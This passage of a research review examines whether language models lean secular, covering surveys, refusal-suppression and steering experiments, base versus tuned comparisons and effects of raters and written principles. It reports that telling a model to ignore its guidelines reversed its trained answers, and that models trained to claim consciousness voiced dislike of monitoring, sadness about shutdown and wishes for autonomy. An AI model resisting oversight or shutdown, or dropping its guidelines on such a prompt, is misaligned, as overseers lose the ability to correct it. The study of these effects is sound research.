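The philosopher David Freeborn also gave the survey to several models and found that they often agreed with each other where philosophers disagree. In excerpts published in Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, he is wary of calling the answers beliefs but thinks they are some indication of what most users will encounter.

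The models' answers may partly be guesses about what philosophers think. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) found that models asked to imitate philosophers produce too much consensus, partly because they give specialists in the same field overly similar views. A model that answers "atheism" based on a rough impression of philosophers' views may have no stable tendency to treat God as unreal when a user asks for help with a prayer.

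### Forced choices and open answers

Many of these questionnaires make a model choose an answer. A model that has to give a single number can't skip a question, accept more than one answer or pick "other", as philosophers who took the PhilPapers survey could. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* counts those responses separately, and about 9% of the philosophers chose "other" on whether any knowledge is independent of experience.

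Without that pressure, models often decline to take a side. Religion Unplugged's *Human Influence Can Shape AI Responses to Theological Questions* describes a study that asked seven models open questions, including "Does God exist?" and "Did Jesus rise from the dead?". Many of the answers were practically identical. Llama's answer to why God allows suffering began with the observation that the question has long puzzled theologians. A model could give that reply whether it would rate God's existence at 10 or at 60. When The Economist asked whether schools should teach children about gender identity, Claude gave the arguments on both sides and refused to choose. Results will depend on whether researchers drop such refusals, count them as a middle answer, or report them as refusals.

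Lopez-Sola and colleagues have no human results for their worldview questionnaire, so they can rank models against one another but cannot show that models are more materialist than the public. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu used 260 questions from the World Values Survey and found that answers cluster more by the language of the question than by the model, so results in English may not hold in other languages.

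### What would settle how secular the models are

The most useful test would put the same few claims to the same current models in several forms, and publish the answer to each question as well as the overall score. For life after death, a researcher could ask for a probability, offer a choice of yes, no or "no view", and ask an open-ended question. The researcher should also ask about the opposite claim. If a model gives "some form of life continues after death" a probability of 40% and "death is the complete end of a person" 35%, the two don't add up to 100%, so they cannot both be good estimates. If it gives both claims 80%, it is probably just agreeing with whatever claim it is shown.

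The human comparison should include both believers and unbelievers answering the same questions, and it should report the spread of their answers as well as the average. That would show whether a model's answers differ from nearly everyone's or resemble those of a secular minority.

Researchers also need to check whether a model expresses the same view when it responds to ordinary requests. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood gave 55 World Values Survey items to Claude Sonnet, both as survey questions and as requests for advice. The same design would work for questions about the afterlife. If a model rates an afterlife unlikely only when a questionnaire requires a number, and otherwise treats the matter as open, then its questionnaire answers exaggerate how secular it is.

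## What changes when safety tuning is undone

A questionnaire can show that a tuned model doubts an afterlife, but not whether safety tuning caused the doubt. The main evidence that safety tuning makes models less religious is a July 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues, most of whom work at Google. They asked three tuned models the same kinds of question before and after altering the models' internal activity. Afterward, the models gave more credence to an afterlife, ghosts and the minds of animals. The team suspects that training models to deny their own consciousness helped cause the original doubts. The published numbers support a weaker conclusion, especially about God.

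### Three small models and two interventions

The models were Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of adjustable connections. In Live Science's *Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models*, the AI researcher Nell Watson cautions that developers may tune their most advanced models quite differently from small ones like these.

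In the first intervention, the team suppressed an internal signal involved in refusing harmful requests. They treated the modified model as a stand-in for the same model without safety tuning.

The second intervention is steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity while it runs. The team steered the models toward claiming to be conscious, in four steps:

1. They took 3,096 pairs of questions and answers that James Chua and colleagues had published. In some, the model affirms that it is conscious. In the others it denies this, for example with "I am not sentient".
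2. They ran most of the pairs through each model and recorded its activity at one layer, which is one stage in the network's calculations. The activity is a long list of numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a space with very many dimensions.
3. They averaged the points for the affirming answers (μ_affirm) and for the denying answers (μ_deny). The arrow from the second average to the first, scaled to a length of 1, is the "consciousness vector": v = (μ_affirm − μ_deny) / ‖μ_affirm − μ_deny‖.
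4. While the model worked on a new question, they added this arrow to its activity x at that layer, multiplied by a strength c: x′ = x + c·v.

The team tried steering at many layers and strengths. They kept only settings that raised the model's ratings of its own consciousness by 2 to 7 points out of 10 and lowered its score on a general knowledge test by no more than four percentage points. Because the team chose settings that make steered models claim to be conscious, the informative results are the changes in the models' other answers.

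### The answers before and after

Kim and colleagues ran four experiments. In the first, they suppressed the refusal signal and asked models to rate how far various things have minds ("To what extent does a cheetah experience emotions?"), from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("very much"). They also asked about the model's own mind, God, and 13 supposed phenomena such as ghosts, karma and witches. In the second, they checked whether the models could still work out what people in a story think and want. In the third, they repeated the measurements with steering. In the fourth, they used 95 questions from the General Social Survey, the American poll cited earlier for its figures on the afterlife.

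The table shows the averages for the three models. The human figures on minds come from 500 Americans surveyed in 2023, and the other human figures come from the General Social Survey.

| Question | Tuned model | Refusal signal suppressed | Steered | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own mind (0 to 10) | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |
| Minds in chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Minds in technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
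| Minds in mountains, trees, wind and sea | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Minds in animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Minds in humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |
| Belief in God (1 to 6) | 4.58 | 4.81 | 5.01 | – |
| Supernatural belief (0 to 3) | 1.20 | 1.63 | 2.11 | – |
| Life after death (−1 for no, +1 for yes) | −0.73 | −0.07 | +0.53 | +0.61 |

Suppressing the refusal signal raised the share of yes answers about life after death from 14% to about 47%, and steering raised it to 77%. Suppression closed about half the gap between the models and the public, and steering closed most of it.

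Suppression did not measurably affect the models' ability to reason about other people's thoughts. Kim and colleagues conclude that developers can discourage claims of consciousness without damaging this ability. They say steering does not harm it either, but their supplement shows that steered models' scores on one of the two tests fell by 6.8 percentage points, from 40.5%.

### How close the answers came to people's

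For the General Social Survey, the team measured how far the models' answers were from the public's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(k) × log [p(k) / m(k)]

Here p(k) is the share of people who choose answer k, m(k) is the probability that the model chooses it, and the sum runs over all available answers. D is zero when p and m are identical. It grows quickly when a model almost never gives an answer that many people give.

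Calculated from the rounded shares for life after death, the divergence D is about 1.1 for the tuned models, 0.2 after suppression and less than 0.01 under steering. Across all 95 questions, suppression reduced D by 0.31 on average and steering reduced it by 0.83. On the 42 questions about religion, the reductions were 0.22 and 0.83.

A model can also reduce D by becoming less decided. If it answered the afterlife question by flipping a coin, its divergence from Americans would be about 0.2, the same as after suppression. Steering produced a lower divergence than that, so random answering cannot explain its effect.

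Many of the religious questions also share a weakness with those Liu and colleagues used, because a model has no true answer to whether it had a bar mitzvah or keeps a crucifix at home. Matching Americans' answers to these questions is therefore weak evidence of a model's stance on God.

### Why denying consciousness might weaken belief in spirits

People who readily see minds in animals and objects also tend to hold supernatural beliefs, perhaps because gods, ghosts and surviving souls are minds without ordinary bodies. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that language models picked up the same association from human writing. If so, training a model to deny that it has a mind could also weaken its tendency to attribute minds to cows, rivers, the dead and God. Winnie Street, one of the researchers, told Live Science that these attributions are interconnected inside the model, so suppressing one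 kind suppresses the others.

The models' answers partly fit this. The models rated their own minds about as highly as those of chatbots in general, and both ratings rose together under each intervention. Steering and suppression also tended to move the same survey answers in the same direction, although the team derived the two interventions from different material.

The team also looked for the link inside Llama by comparing the angles between directions in its internal activity before and after post-training. Two directions are unrelated at 90° and opposite at 180°. The angle between the directions for refusing harmful requests and for attributing minds to things widened from 100° to 110°. The angle between refusing and claiming consciousness widened from 94° to 100°, while the angle between refusing and reasoning about other people's thoughts stayed at 86°. Kim and colleagues interpret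 this to mean that the model came to treat talk of non-human minds as if it were unsafe.

The result is probably about minds in particular. Training might instead have drawn all negative replies together, since "I don't think a robot is conscious" resembles a refusal. The team tested a version of this explanation by swapping the mental attributes for physical ones, such as a robot's durability, and found no significant change in the angle. The angles are still only modest evidence that post-training linked consciousness claims with harm, because 100° is close to the 90° between unrelated directions and the comparison covers one model. They also don't show whether the link extends to religion, because the team did not measure a direction for God or the afterlife.

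Kim and colleagues admit they have not shown that denying consciousness causes the other changes. They say future studies would have to rule out other effects of safety training that could produce the same pattern.

### How firm the result on God is

The survey's question about God has six possible answers, from not believing (1) to knowing that God exists (6). A 4 means believing some of the time, and a 5 means believing with doubts. With safety tuning intact, the models averaged 4.58, so they already leaned toward belief. Suppression raised the average by 0.23 points, and steering raised it by 0.43.

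The models behind the average also differed widely. Gemma-2-2B scored exactly 5.00 in all three conditions. Llama's score rose from 4.13 to 4.66 with the refusal signal suppressed but only to 4.41 with steering, although steering is supposed to have the stronger effect. Gemma-2-9B's score rose from 4.55 to 4.82 with suppression and to 5.48 with steering, so this model accounts for most of the effect of steering.

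*Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, March 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, reported a much larger effect of suppression on the same three models' belief in God, 2.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The team had used a different question and asked the models to reason before answering. When the models answered straight away, the effect shrank to 0.43. The table shows how much suppression changed each model's score.

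| Version | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, with reasoning (0 to 10) | +2.81 | +6.00 | 0.00 |
| March, without reasoning (0 to 10) | +1.02 | 0.00 | +0.30 |
| July (1 to 6) | +0.53 | 0.00 | +0.27 |

Gemma-2-2B's score for belief in God changed more than any other model's in one version of the procedure and did not change in the others. Because the score depends so much on the procedure, it is poor evidence of the model's stance. Llama is the only model whose score rose in every version.

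The July paper is also unclear about which question produced its figures. The main text describes the six answers listed above, but the supplement gives the wording from March, which has four answers and a scale from 0 to 10. The March wording is probably a leftover, since the supplement's results use a scale from 1 to 6. One of the supplement's tables also gives slightly different averages. In that table, the starting score is 4.50 and the two interventions barely differ, with suppression adding 0.33 points and steering adding 0.37.

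In the fourth experiment, answers to a question about God changed more, from +0.03 to +0.33 with suppression and +0.52 with steering, on the scale from −1 to +1. Americans averaged +0.58. But the tuned models' score of 4.58 out of 6 would be about +0.43 on that scale, so they look neutral about God on one measure and fairly devout on the other. The two results may come from different questions, since the survey has several about God.

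The scale for supernatural belief has a similar problem. The results use scores from 0 to 3, while the methods section describes scores of 0, 1, 3 and 4. A supplementary table that uses the longer scale gives a starting score of 1.90 and increases of 0.50 and 0.79. Belief rises on both scales, so the direction of the change is fairly certain, but its size is unclear.

### More belief, or more agreement with everything

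Steered models may be agreeing with whatever a question suggests. Kim and colleagues' best argument against this is that the models' ratings of human minds barely changed. A model that had started to agree with everything should have rated human minds higher too.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because under steering chatbots, cars, mountains, cows and humans all averaged between 6.8 and 7.6. The rating for humans was already 7.00, so a general pull toward 7 would have left it unchanged. In Gemma-2-9B, where the rating for humans started higher, it fell from 7.72 to 6.84.

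Ratings of supernatural phenomena also levelled out. On a scale where 2 means "probably does exist", the models rated vampires at 0.84 and hypnotism, a real practice, at 1.82 before steering. Afterwards, all 13 phenomena scored between 2.05 and 2.16. Vampires, witches and werewolves rose the most because they had started lowest. A person who came to believe in ghosts would not usually come to believe equally in werewolves.

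Steering also made the models' views on minds less like people's. Americans rate animals 4.4 points above technology, compared with 2.2 points for the tuned models and 0.7 for the steered models. Across the four categories with human data, the tuned models differed from people by an average of 0.6 points, the models with the refusal signal suppressed by 1.6, and the steered models by 3.8. The tuned models were closest to people overall on this questionnaire and were far off only about animals, although the paper's title refers to restoring "human beliefs and values".

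Guan tried to repeat the steering on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, using the same published question pairs. Guan asked the models whether they have feelings, but also whether they hold a passport or a driver's licence, a check that Kim and colleagues did not report for their steered models. In Qwen, the difference between adding and subtracting the vector was 3.5 points out of 9 for mental attributes and 3.4 for the plainly false ones. The model's general knowledge was unaffected. Guan attributes the result to the question pairs, nearly all of which concern mental attributes, so the vector mixes claiming to be conscious with saying yes to any question about oneself.

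When Guan used the vector on the village stories described earlier, Llama's estimates rose by 22 points for natural explanations and by 38 for spiritual ones. A third of the replies broke off before reaching an answer, so the steering was probably too strong. Guan does not treat these runs as evidence about how models think about spirits, but they are the closest thing to a replication so far. They show that a consciousness vector can raise belief in spirits without being specific to consciousness.

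Acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of the question, is a less likely explanation for the unaltered models' answers. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models on questions about legal texts and found that in English they leaned toward "no", often even when "no" meant agreeing with the claim. If the three unaltered models lean the same way, some of their denial of an afterlife may be a preference for the word "no".

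The instructions may have made this worse. Kim and colleagues' example of the afterlife question offers only "yes" and "no", but the instructions let the model decline "by selecting the neutral option". With no such option, a model trained to avoid religious opinions might choose "no" as the closest thing to declining. Suppressing its tendency to refuse could then produce more "yes" answers without changing the probability it assigns to an afterlife.

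The effects of suppressing the refusal signal are harder to dismiss than those of steering. The models gave higher ratings, but still placed humans above animals and animals above machines, as a sensible person would.

### Whether denying consciousness is the cause

Suppressing safety tuning in Gemma-2-9B strengthened several of its other beliefs, even though the model kept denying that it was conscious. Its rating of its own consciousness rose only from 0.00 to 0.15 out of 10, and its rating of its own soul from 0.00 to 0.39. Its rating of animal minds rose from 2.92 to 4.12, its supernatural belief from 0.78 to 1.12, and its belief in God by about a quarter of a point. The model also described itself as more of an agent, so its view of itself did change somewhat. But if training the model to deny its own consciousness had weakened its other beliefs, they should have recovered mainly when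 the denials stopped, so something else must explain at least part of the change.

Llama also fits the hypothesis poorly, but for a different reason. Its tuned version never firmly denied being conscious. It rated its own consciousness at 5.34 and its soul at 5.86, far above either Gemma model, but scored lowest of the three on belief in God. However, Llama scored highest on supernatural belief, and three models are too few to establish a pattern.

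The supernatural beliefs that rose are also not quite the ones the hypothesis predicts. Suppression raised belief in astrology (by 0.53 points) and crystal healing (0.51), which mostly concern stars and stones, more than belief in ghosts (0.35) and communicating with the dead (0.40), which concern minds. All four started at similar levels. This looks more like a general drop in scepticism than a recovery of belief in minds.

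The first step in the hypothesis, that developers train models to deny being conscious, has better support. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced such denials through the training of OLMo 2, a small model whose developers publish its training data. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears about 0.3 times per billion tokens in a collection resembling its pre-training text, but between 2,400 and 2,900 times per billion in the sample conversations used to tune it. The resulting denials are easy to reverse. When asked whether it was conscious, the model said no 23 times out of 25, but when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes 19 times out of 25.

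The strength of this habit varies by developer. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 67 pairs of base and tuned models and found that post-training had almost no average effect on whether models claim distress, loss of control and similar states, because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

Training a model to make the opposite claim, that it is conscious, can also change the other preferences it expresses. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) reports that Chua and colleagues trained models on text that claims consciousness, and that the models then expressed preferences that appeared nowhere in that text. These included dislike of having their reasoning monitored, sadness about being shut down, and a desire for lasting memory and more autonomy. The models also claimed to deserve moral consideration.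 The effects were stronger in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 than in two open models. This makes it more plausible that training a model to describe itself one way changes its answers on other subjects. However, all the changes the paper lists concern the model itself, and none is religious.

Ishikawa and colleagues rewarded five small models for answering questions such as "Do you fear death?" as a person might. These models did worse than models trained in the opposite direction when tested for truthfulness on questions that included common myths and superstitions. Training a model to answer like a person may therefore also lead it to repeat popular errors.

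This suggests a simpler explanation for the effects of steering. In human writing, nearly everyone who claims to be conscious is a person, and most Americans believe in God and an afterlife. Pushing a model to claim consciousness may therefore make it write like a typical person, with a person's religion, prayers and self-esteem. Geoff Keeling, another member of the team, made a similar point about chatbots that seem self-aware, telling Live Science that human-like answers are no great surprise if you coax a model hard enough into "the headspace of a human". Guan's passport result also fits this explanation, since people hold passports. A researcher could test whether the steered model is instead agreeing with whatever it is asked by asking if it has gills, since a model writing as a person would say no.

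If steering works this way, its effect on belief in God would be real, but it would not show that training models to deny consciousness had lowered that belief. A model steered into a religious role would profess faith whether or not earlier training had made it less likely to do so.

### What the interventions leave open

Kim and colleagues did not ask a base model about God, spirits or the afterlife, so they did not directly test whether the models held these beliefs before safety tuning, which the word "restores" in the paper's title implies. They say they had no access to the base versions of the Gemma models, though Google has published them, and they used Llama's base version only to measure angles. A model with its refusal signal suppressed keeps everything else it learned in post-training, so it is weak evidence of what the model was like before tuning.

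There is also no good evidence that tuned models hide a belief in their own consciousness that steering could uncover. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) questioned models of up to 120 billion parameters, then examined their internal activity for signs that they treated the opposite of what they said as true. The models denied being sentient, and the researchers found no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. Kim and colleagues built their vector from the difference between affirming and denying answers. Šekrst makes the related objection that adding this vector shows only that a model's claims depend on whatever inside it produces such claims, not that they depend on a state the claims describe.

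The same objection applies to the steered models' answers about life after death. A supporter of honest uncertainty wants a model's estimate to respond to reasons, and adding a vector changes the estimate without supplying a reason. Someone who favours deference might welcome an average answer closer to the American average, but would be unlikely to welcome an equal readiness to believe in werewolves.

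In a direct test, developers would train one copy of a model to deny being conscious, give a second copy the same amount of training on an unrelated subject, and ask both about God, the afterlife and the minds of animals. If only the first became more sceptical, that would strongly support the hypothesis. A remedy suggested by Kim's team, according to Live Science, could extend the test by using training data that discourages a model from claiming consciousness but rewards it for recognising the minds of animals. If that worked, developers could stop a chatbot from telling users that it is conscious without making it more doubtful about other minds or having to weaken its refusals of harmful requests.

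## Whether post-training or something else causes the tilt

The clearest way to find out whether post-training makes a model more secular is to ask the base model and the tuned one the same questions. Kim and colleagues only approximated this comparison by altering finished models. Lopez-Sola and colleagues made it directly for one pair, the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, in a study of eight tuned models from six companies.

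### One model before and after post-training

They used the Primals Inventory, a psychological questionnaire with 18 statements about what the world is like. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 0 to 5. The totals measure how far someone sees the world as good, safe, enticing (full of beauty and interest) and alive. The "alive" scale comes closest to religion. Its five statements include "Everything happens for a reason and on purpose" and "The universe needs me for something important".

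As a group, the eight tuned models scored below the average of 5,171 adults on all four scales, with the widest gap on "alive". The table compares people with the two versions of Llama. The human range runs from one standard deviation below the average to one above, and covers about two-thirds of people. The last column gives the scores of an imaginary respondent who strongly agrees with every statement.

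| Scale | Human average | Human range | Base Llama | Tuned Llama | Always "strongly agree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.35 | 2.62–4.08 | In range | Below range | 2.7–3.0 |
| Safe | 2.88 | 1.97–3.79 | In range | Below range | 2.5 |
| Enticing | 3.83 | 3.06–4.60 | Just below | No clear change | 2.9 |
| Alive | 3.01 | 1.86–4.16 | In range | Below range | 4.0 |

Post-training barely changed Llama's "enticing" score, so the model did not simply become more negative about everything. The other three scores fell, but only the drops in "safe" and "alive" are separate evidence, because every statement that counts toward "good" also counts toward one of the other scales.

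It is less certain that the base model had a human-like outlook before post-training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave multiple-choice opinion questions to three small base models, which picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time. Lopez-Sola's team listed "Strongly agree" first. Because many of the statements are worded negatively, a model that always chose "Strongly agree" would get middling scores. Those scores would fall within the human range on the same three scales as base Llama's, and just below that range on "enticing". Base Llama's answers varied between runs, so it was not simply choosing the first option every time, but its human-like averages are weak evidence of a human-like outlook.

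The team gave the base model only this questionnaire, not their longer one about God, matter and spirit. The comparison therefore covers views on cosmic purpose but does not directly test views on God, souls or life after death.

On the longer questionnaire, all eight tuned models agreed on 53 of the 119 positions. Three of the five subjects on which they differed most matter to religion: whether morality comes from something beyond humans, whether tradition is a reliable source of knowledge, and whether prayer, ritual or magic can change the world. If post-training pushes models toward materialism, it does not push them equally far.

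### What early OpenAI models had in common with the non-religious

An older comparison covers more opinions but less metaphysics. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans. They used 1,498 poll questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and health, and calculated how similar each model was to each group:

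similarity = average over all questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, and W is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the group's. If everyone in a group picks the first of four options and the model always picks the second, W is 1 and the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

The base models were closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, well-off and well-educated people, and to people with no religion or a religion other than Buddhism, Hinduism or Islam.

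The figures for political groups show how such a change can happen. Between OpenAI's base model davinci and its tuned model text-davinci-003, similarity to very conservative Americans fell from 0.772 to 0.661, and similarity to very liberal ones fell from 0.768 to 0.711. The tuned model was less similar to both groups, but it ended up closer to the liberals than to the conservatives because its similarity to the conservatives fell more.

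Part of the reason is that text-davinci-003 usually gave one option a probability above 99%, whereas real groups are divided. If a base model gives "no" a slightly higher probability than "yes" when asked about life after death, the tuned model could answer "no" almost every time, even if nobody involved in its post-training had a view on it.

These results are only indirect evidence of a secular tilt. Opinions on topics such as guns don't show whether someone believes in God, and on questions about religion, text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives. OpenAI also built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model than davinci, so some of the difference may come from pre-training. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models, which suggests that post-training doesn't always produce the shift.

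### Spiritual language in tuned models

Tuned models also give some answers that sound far from materialist. All eight models in Lopez-Sola and colleagues' study chose the answer that the highest state of consciousness goes beyond the individual personality, "as in peak or mystical experiences". The only other option placed it within the ordinary self. A Sufi or a Zen teacher would probably choose the same answer as the models, but so might a neuroscientist who regards mystical experiences as valuable states of the brain.

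Models can drift into spiritual language when they talk to each other. In 2025 Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude, left to converse, tended toward profuse gratitude and abstract, meditative expression. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a process tends to settle into.

Lopez-Sola's team repeated the experiment with seven models. They told two copies of each model that they were free to explore any topic, opened with "Hello!" and let the copies exchange 60 messages. An AI judge then sorted each conversation into one of six phases, from ordinary talk to compressed spiritual symbols. Four of the models (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3 235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash) reached the spiritual phases before the halfway point and stayed there. One Claude conversation wound down "in profound gratitude and peaceful silence". Claude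 Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3 rarely got past the earlier phases. One Grok conversation ended up tracking the court dates of a lawsuit about a flood.

So post-training does not remove spiritual language from these models. It is much less clear whether the conversations express any belief. A model can talk about silence and oneness without committing to any doctrine or taking a position on life after death. The instructions also invited the models to follow any direction "that calls to you", which may have encouraged a mystical tone.

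After the conversations, the models scored higher on all four scales of the Primals Inventory. They were also more likely to say that nature is conscious and less likely to favour mechanical explanations. But conversations that never turned spiritual raised most of the scores too, so the length and open-endedness of an exchange may matter more than its content.

Post-training could even cause the drift. Two assistants trained to be warm and appreciative may keep amplifying each other's gratitude until the conversation contains little else. Researchers could check this by running the same conversations between base models.

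### Six possible causes

Several causes could produce a secular tilt, and they make different predictions about how a model answers "Is there life after death?"

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Pre-training text | The base model already leans toward no. |
| Raters' views | The tuned model moves toward the answer its raters would give, and different raters would move it elsewhere. |
| Written principles | The answer changes when the developer changes the rules, especially rules about religion. |
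| Training for factual accuracy | The model becomes more doubtful about astrology and ghosts as well as the afterlife. |
| Caution on sensitive topics | The model declines to answer more often, but is no more likely to say no when it does answer. |
| The assistant role | The model leans toward no when it answers as itself, but not when it plays someone else. |

### Pre-training text

The base models in Santurkar's study gave answers resembling those of Protestants and Catholics, and base Llama did not reject the idea of cosmic purpose. Neither result suggests that pre-training alone makes models secular, but both rely on base models' questionnaire answers, which may mean little. Talkie, the model trained on pre-1931 writing, gave devout answers, which shows that training text can matter.

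Guan suggests a subtler effect of pre-training. Religious writing often treats mystery as meaningful, while scientific writing treats an unexplained mechanism as a gap to fill. A model could learn from this to accept "it's a mystery" from a priest but not from a physicist, without weighing any evidence. Post-training might have the same effect, because developers teach models to treat faith respectfully and to hold science to stricter standards. If post-training is responsible, the double standard should be weaker in base models, but Guan tested only tuned models.

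### The views of raters

Liu, Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence that the opinions in training data can shape a model. They took poll questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans disagree, including 104 questions for a pair of religious groups. They then trained base models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, from entirely one group's to entirely the other's in steps of 10%. To measure the result, they calculated

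agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gives the first and the second group's answer.

The trained models exaggerated the imbalance in their training answers. If 70% of those answers came from one group, the model typically gave that group's answer on more than 70% of the questions covered in training. On other questions it shifted in the same direction, but less. Reasoning before answering removed most of the exaggeration, though the models still learned the majority's preference.

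A modest secular majority among raters could therefore produce a strongly secular model. Hiring a more varied group later might not undo this. In a test with political parties, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced answers restored the balance, but direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a model to favour one reply over another, left the models close to where they had started.

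A tilt can also spread between models. The team had some of their trained models answer 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, general knowledge or mathematics, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the larger ones' preferences, most strongly for the pair of religious groups, although the training text contained no opinion questions. Developers often train models on other models' output, which could be one reason models from different companies give similar answers.

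These experiments show what skewed opinions can do, but they don't show that real raters are secular. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's tuned models matched the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young, college-educated, and Southeast Asian or white. They caution that OpenAI has not published who rated replies for its commercial models. Many people in Southeast Asia are devout, so the raters' own beliefs may explain less of the tilt than their education or the instructions OpenAI gave them.

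### Written principles

Anthropic relies partly on written principles, in a method it calls Constitutional AI. In the early version, an AI model compared possible replies and chose the one that better fitted a short rule, and Anthropic trained Claude on these choices. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the 2023 rules drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and the rules for Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind.

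None of the rules quoted in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) favours a secular answer. One is to choose the reply that discriminates least on grounds that include religion, and another is to choose the reply least likely to offend "a non-western cultural tradition of any sort". If anything, a model that followed the second rule would be less likely to tell a Hindu user that nobody is reborn.

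Pourdavood argues that such rules can still push a model to extremes. Raters' preferences pull a model toward the average rater, but a rule to choose the "least discriminatory" reply has no natural stopping point. Claude Sonnet 4's answers fit this argument. They fell outside the range of the 90 countries' average answers on 31 of the 47 survey questions with enough repeated answers. On homosexuality and sex before marriage, for example, Claude chose the most permissive score every time.

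Claude scored 1.88 on the axis from survival to self-expression, higher than any country, but only 0.44 on the axis from traditional to secular, about level with Germany at 0.41. So Claude was most extreme about tolerance and equality, which its principles mention often, and no more secular than is usual in northern Europe. This is some evidence that the principles shaped its moral views more than its answers about religion.

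Pourdavood could not compare Claude with a version trained without the principles, and acknowledges that pre-training and human feedback may also have contributed. The Economist's survey found many models from other companies at similar extremes, which suggests that Anthropic's rules are not the only cause. Claude Sonnet 4 is older than the January 2026 constitution, which relies more on good judgement than on short rules, so later Claude models may answer differently.

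### Training for accuracy

If developers reward a model for asserting only what good evidence supports, it should become sceptical about many things besides religion. Kim's results fit this prediction. When the team suppressed the refusal signal, belief in astrology and crystal healing rose more than belief in ghosts. But the team was not studying training for accuracy, and no experiment covered here has separated its effects from those of the rest of post-training.

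Accuracy training could also explain the low "alive" score, since no reference work confirms that events happen on purpose. It explains the low "safe" score less well, because a fact-checker would not mark "Most things in the world are good" as false. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in all sorts of requests may come to represent the world as more dangerous. This would be an effect of safety tuning in the narrow sense, but it explains the "alive" score poorly, because a dangerous world can still have a purpose. The two drops may therefore have different causes.

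A naturalist who favours honest uncertainty would accept a tilt that comes from better handling of evidence, but would want to correct one that comes from raters' tastes or an expectation of harm.

### Caution about sensitive topics

Claude's refusals are evidence that caution leads a model to decline to answer more than to deny religious claims. When Pourdavood told Claude to choose the option that best represented its view, it refused 15% of the time. When he sent only the questions, it refused 44% of the time, and many of the extra refusals concerned God, heaven and hell. On the 33 questions that Claude answered under both conditions, its answers were almost identical.

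Caution could still make a model look secular in a survey. If it declines to say whether it believes in heaven but says that abortion can be justified, its score on the traditional-secular axis will depend mostly on its answers about abortion and similar subjects.

Caution cannot fully explain the tilt. When Guan's models had to choose a number, they gave religious beliefs low confidence ratings. Guan points out that this rules out a general reluctance to doubt religion. A model trained only to avoid the subject would be more likely to choose the middle of the scale.

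### The assistant role

Tests have supported the prediction about the assistant role. Guan's six models each averaged at most 3.38 out of 7 for confidence in religious beliefs when they answered as themselves, but between 5.08 and 5.49 when they played people from the original study. The increase is partly unsurprising, because those people held the beliefs in question and the models had descriptions of the people. Still, it shows that post-training had not removed the models' ability to answer as believers.

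Lopez-Sola and colleagues found a similar effect with a much smaller intervention. Adding the single sentence "You are a philosopher" made models more likely to answer that reality has a spiritual dimension. Adding "You are an AI agent" changed few answers, as one would expect if the models were already answering in that role. Neither sentence affected the models' ratings of how good, safe, enticing or alive the world is. The role may therefore explain more of the models' answers about spirituality than of their bleak ratings of the world.

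The role could still have lowered the "alive" score through how the model is trained to describe itself. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* quotes a principle from Claude's early constitution that called for replies presenting Claude as an AI system "and not a human or other entity". That training could easily lead a model to disagree that the universe needs it for something important, regardless of what it would say about God's plans for people.

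Casting a model as an assistant is probably not enough to produce the tilt. Lopez-Sola's team presented every statement to base Llama as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the model still scored in the human range on "alive". The tilt seems to depend on the character that post-training gives the Assistant, which raters, written principles and rewards for accuracy all help to form. Developers might therefore be able to change how the Assistant talks about life after death by giving it better examples of conversations about religion.

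## Whether leaving religion out is itself a stance

Better training examples of how to answer "Is there life after death?" would not help much in conversations where nobody mentions religion. For example, a widower who can't sleep after his wife's funeral might ask only about sleep. If a model gives him and every other mourner only practical advice, some people would call that a bias against religion, while others would say the model answered the question.

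Wingate and colleagues call leaving religion out "omissive bias", and their May 2026 study is the main attempt to measure it.

### How the researchers measured omission

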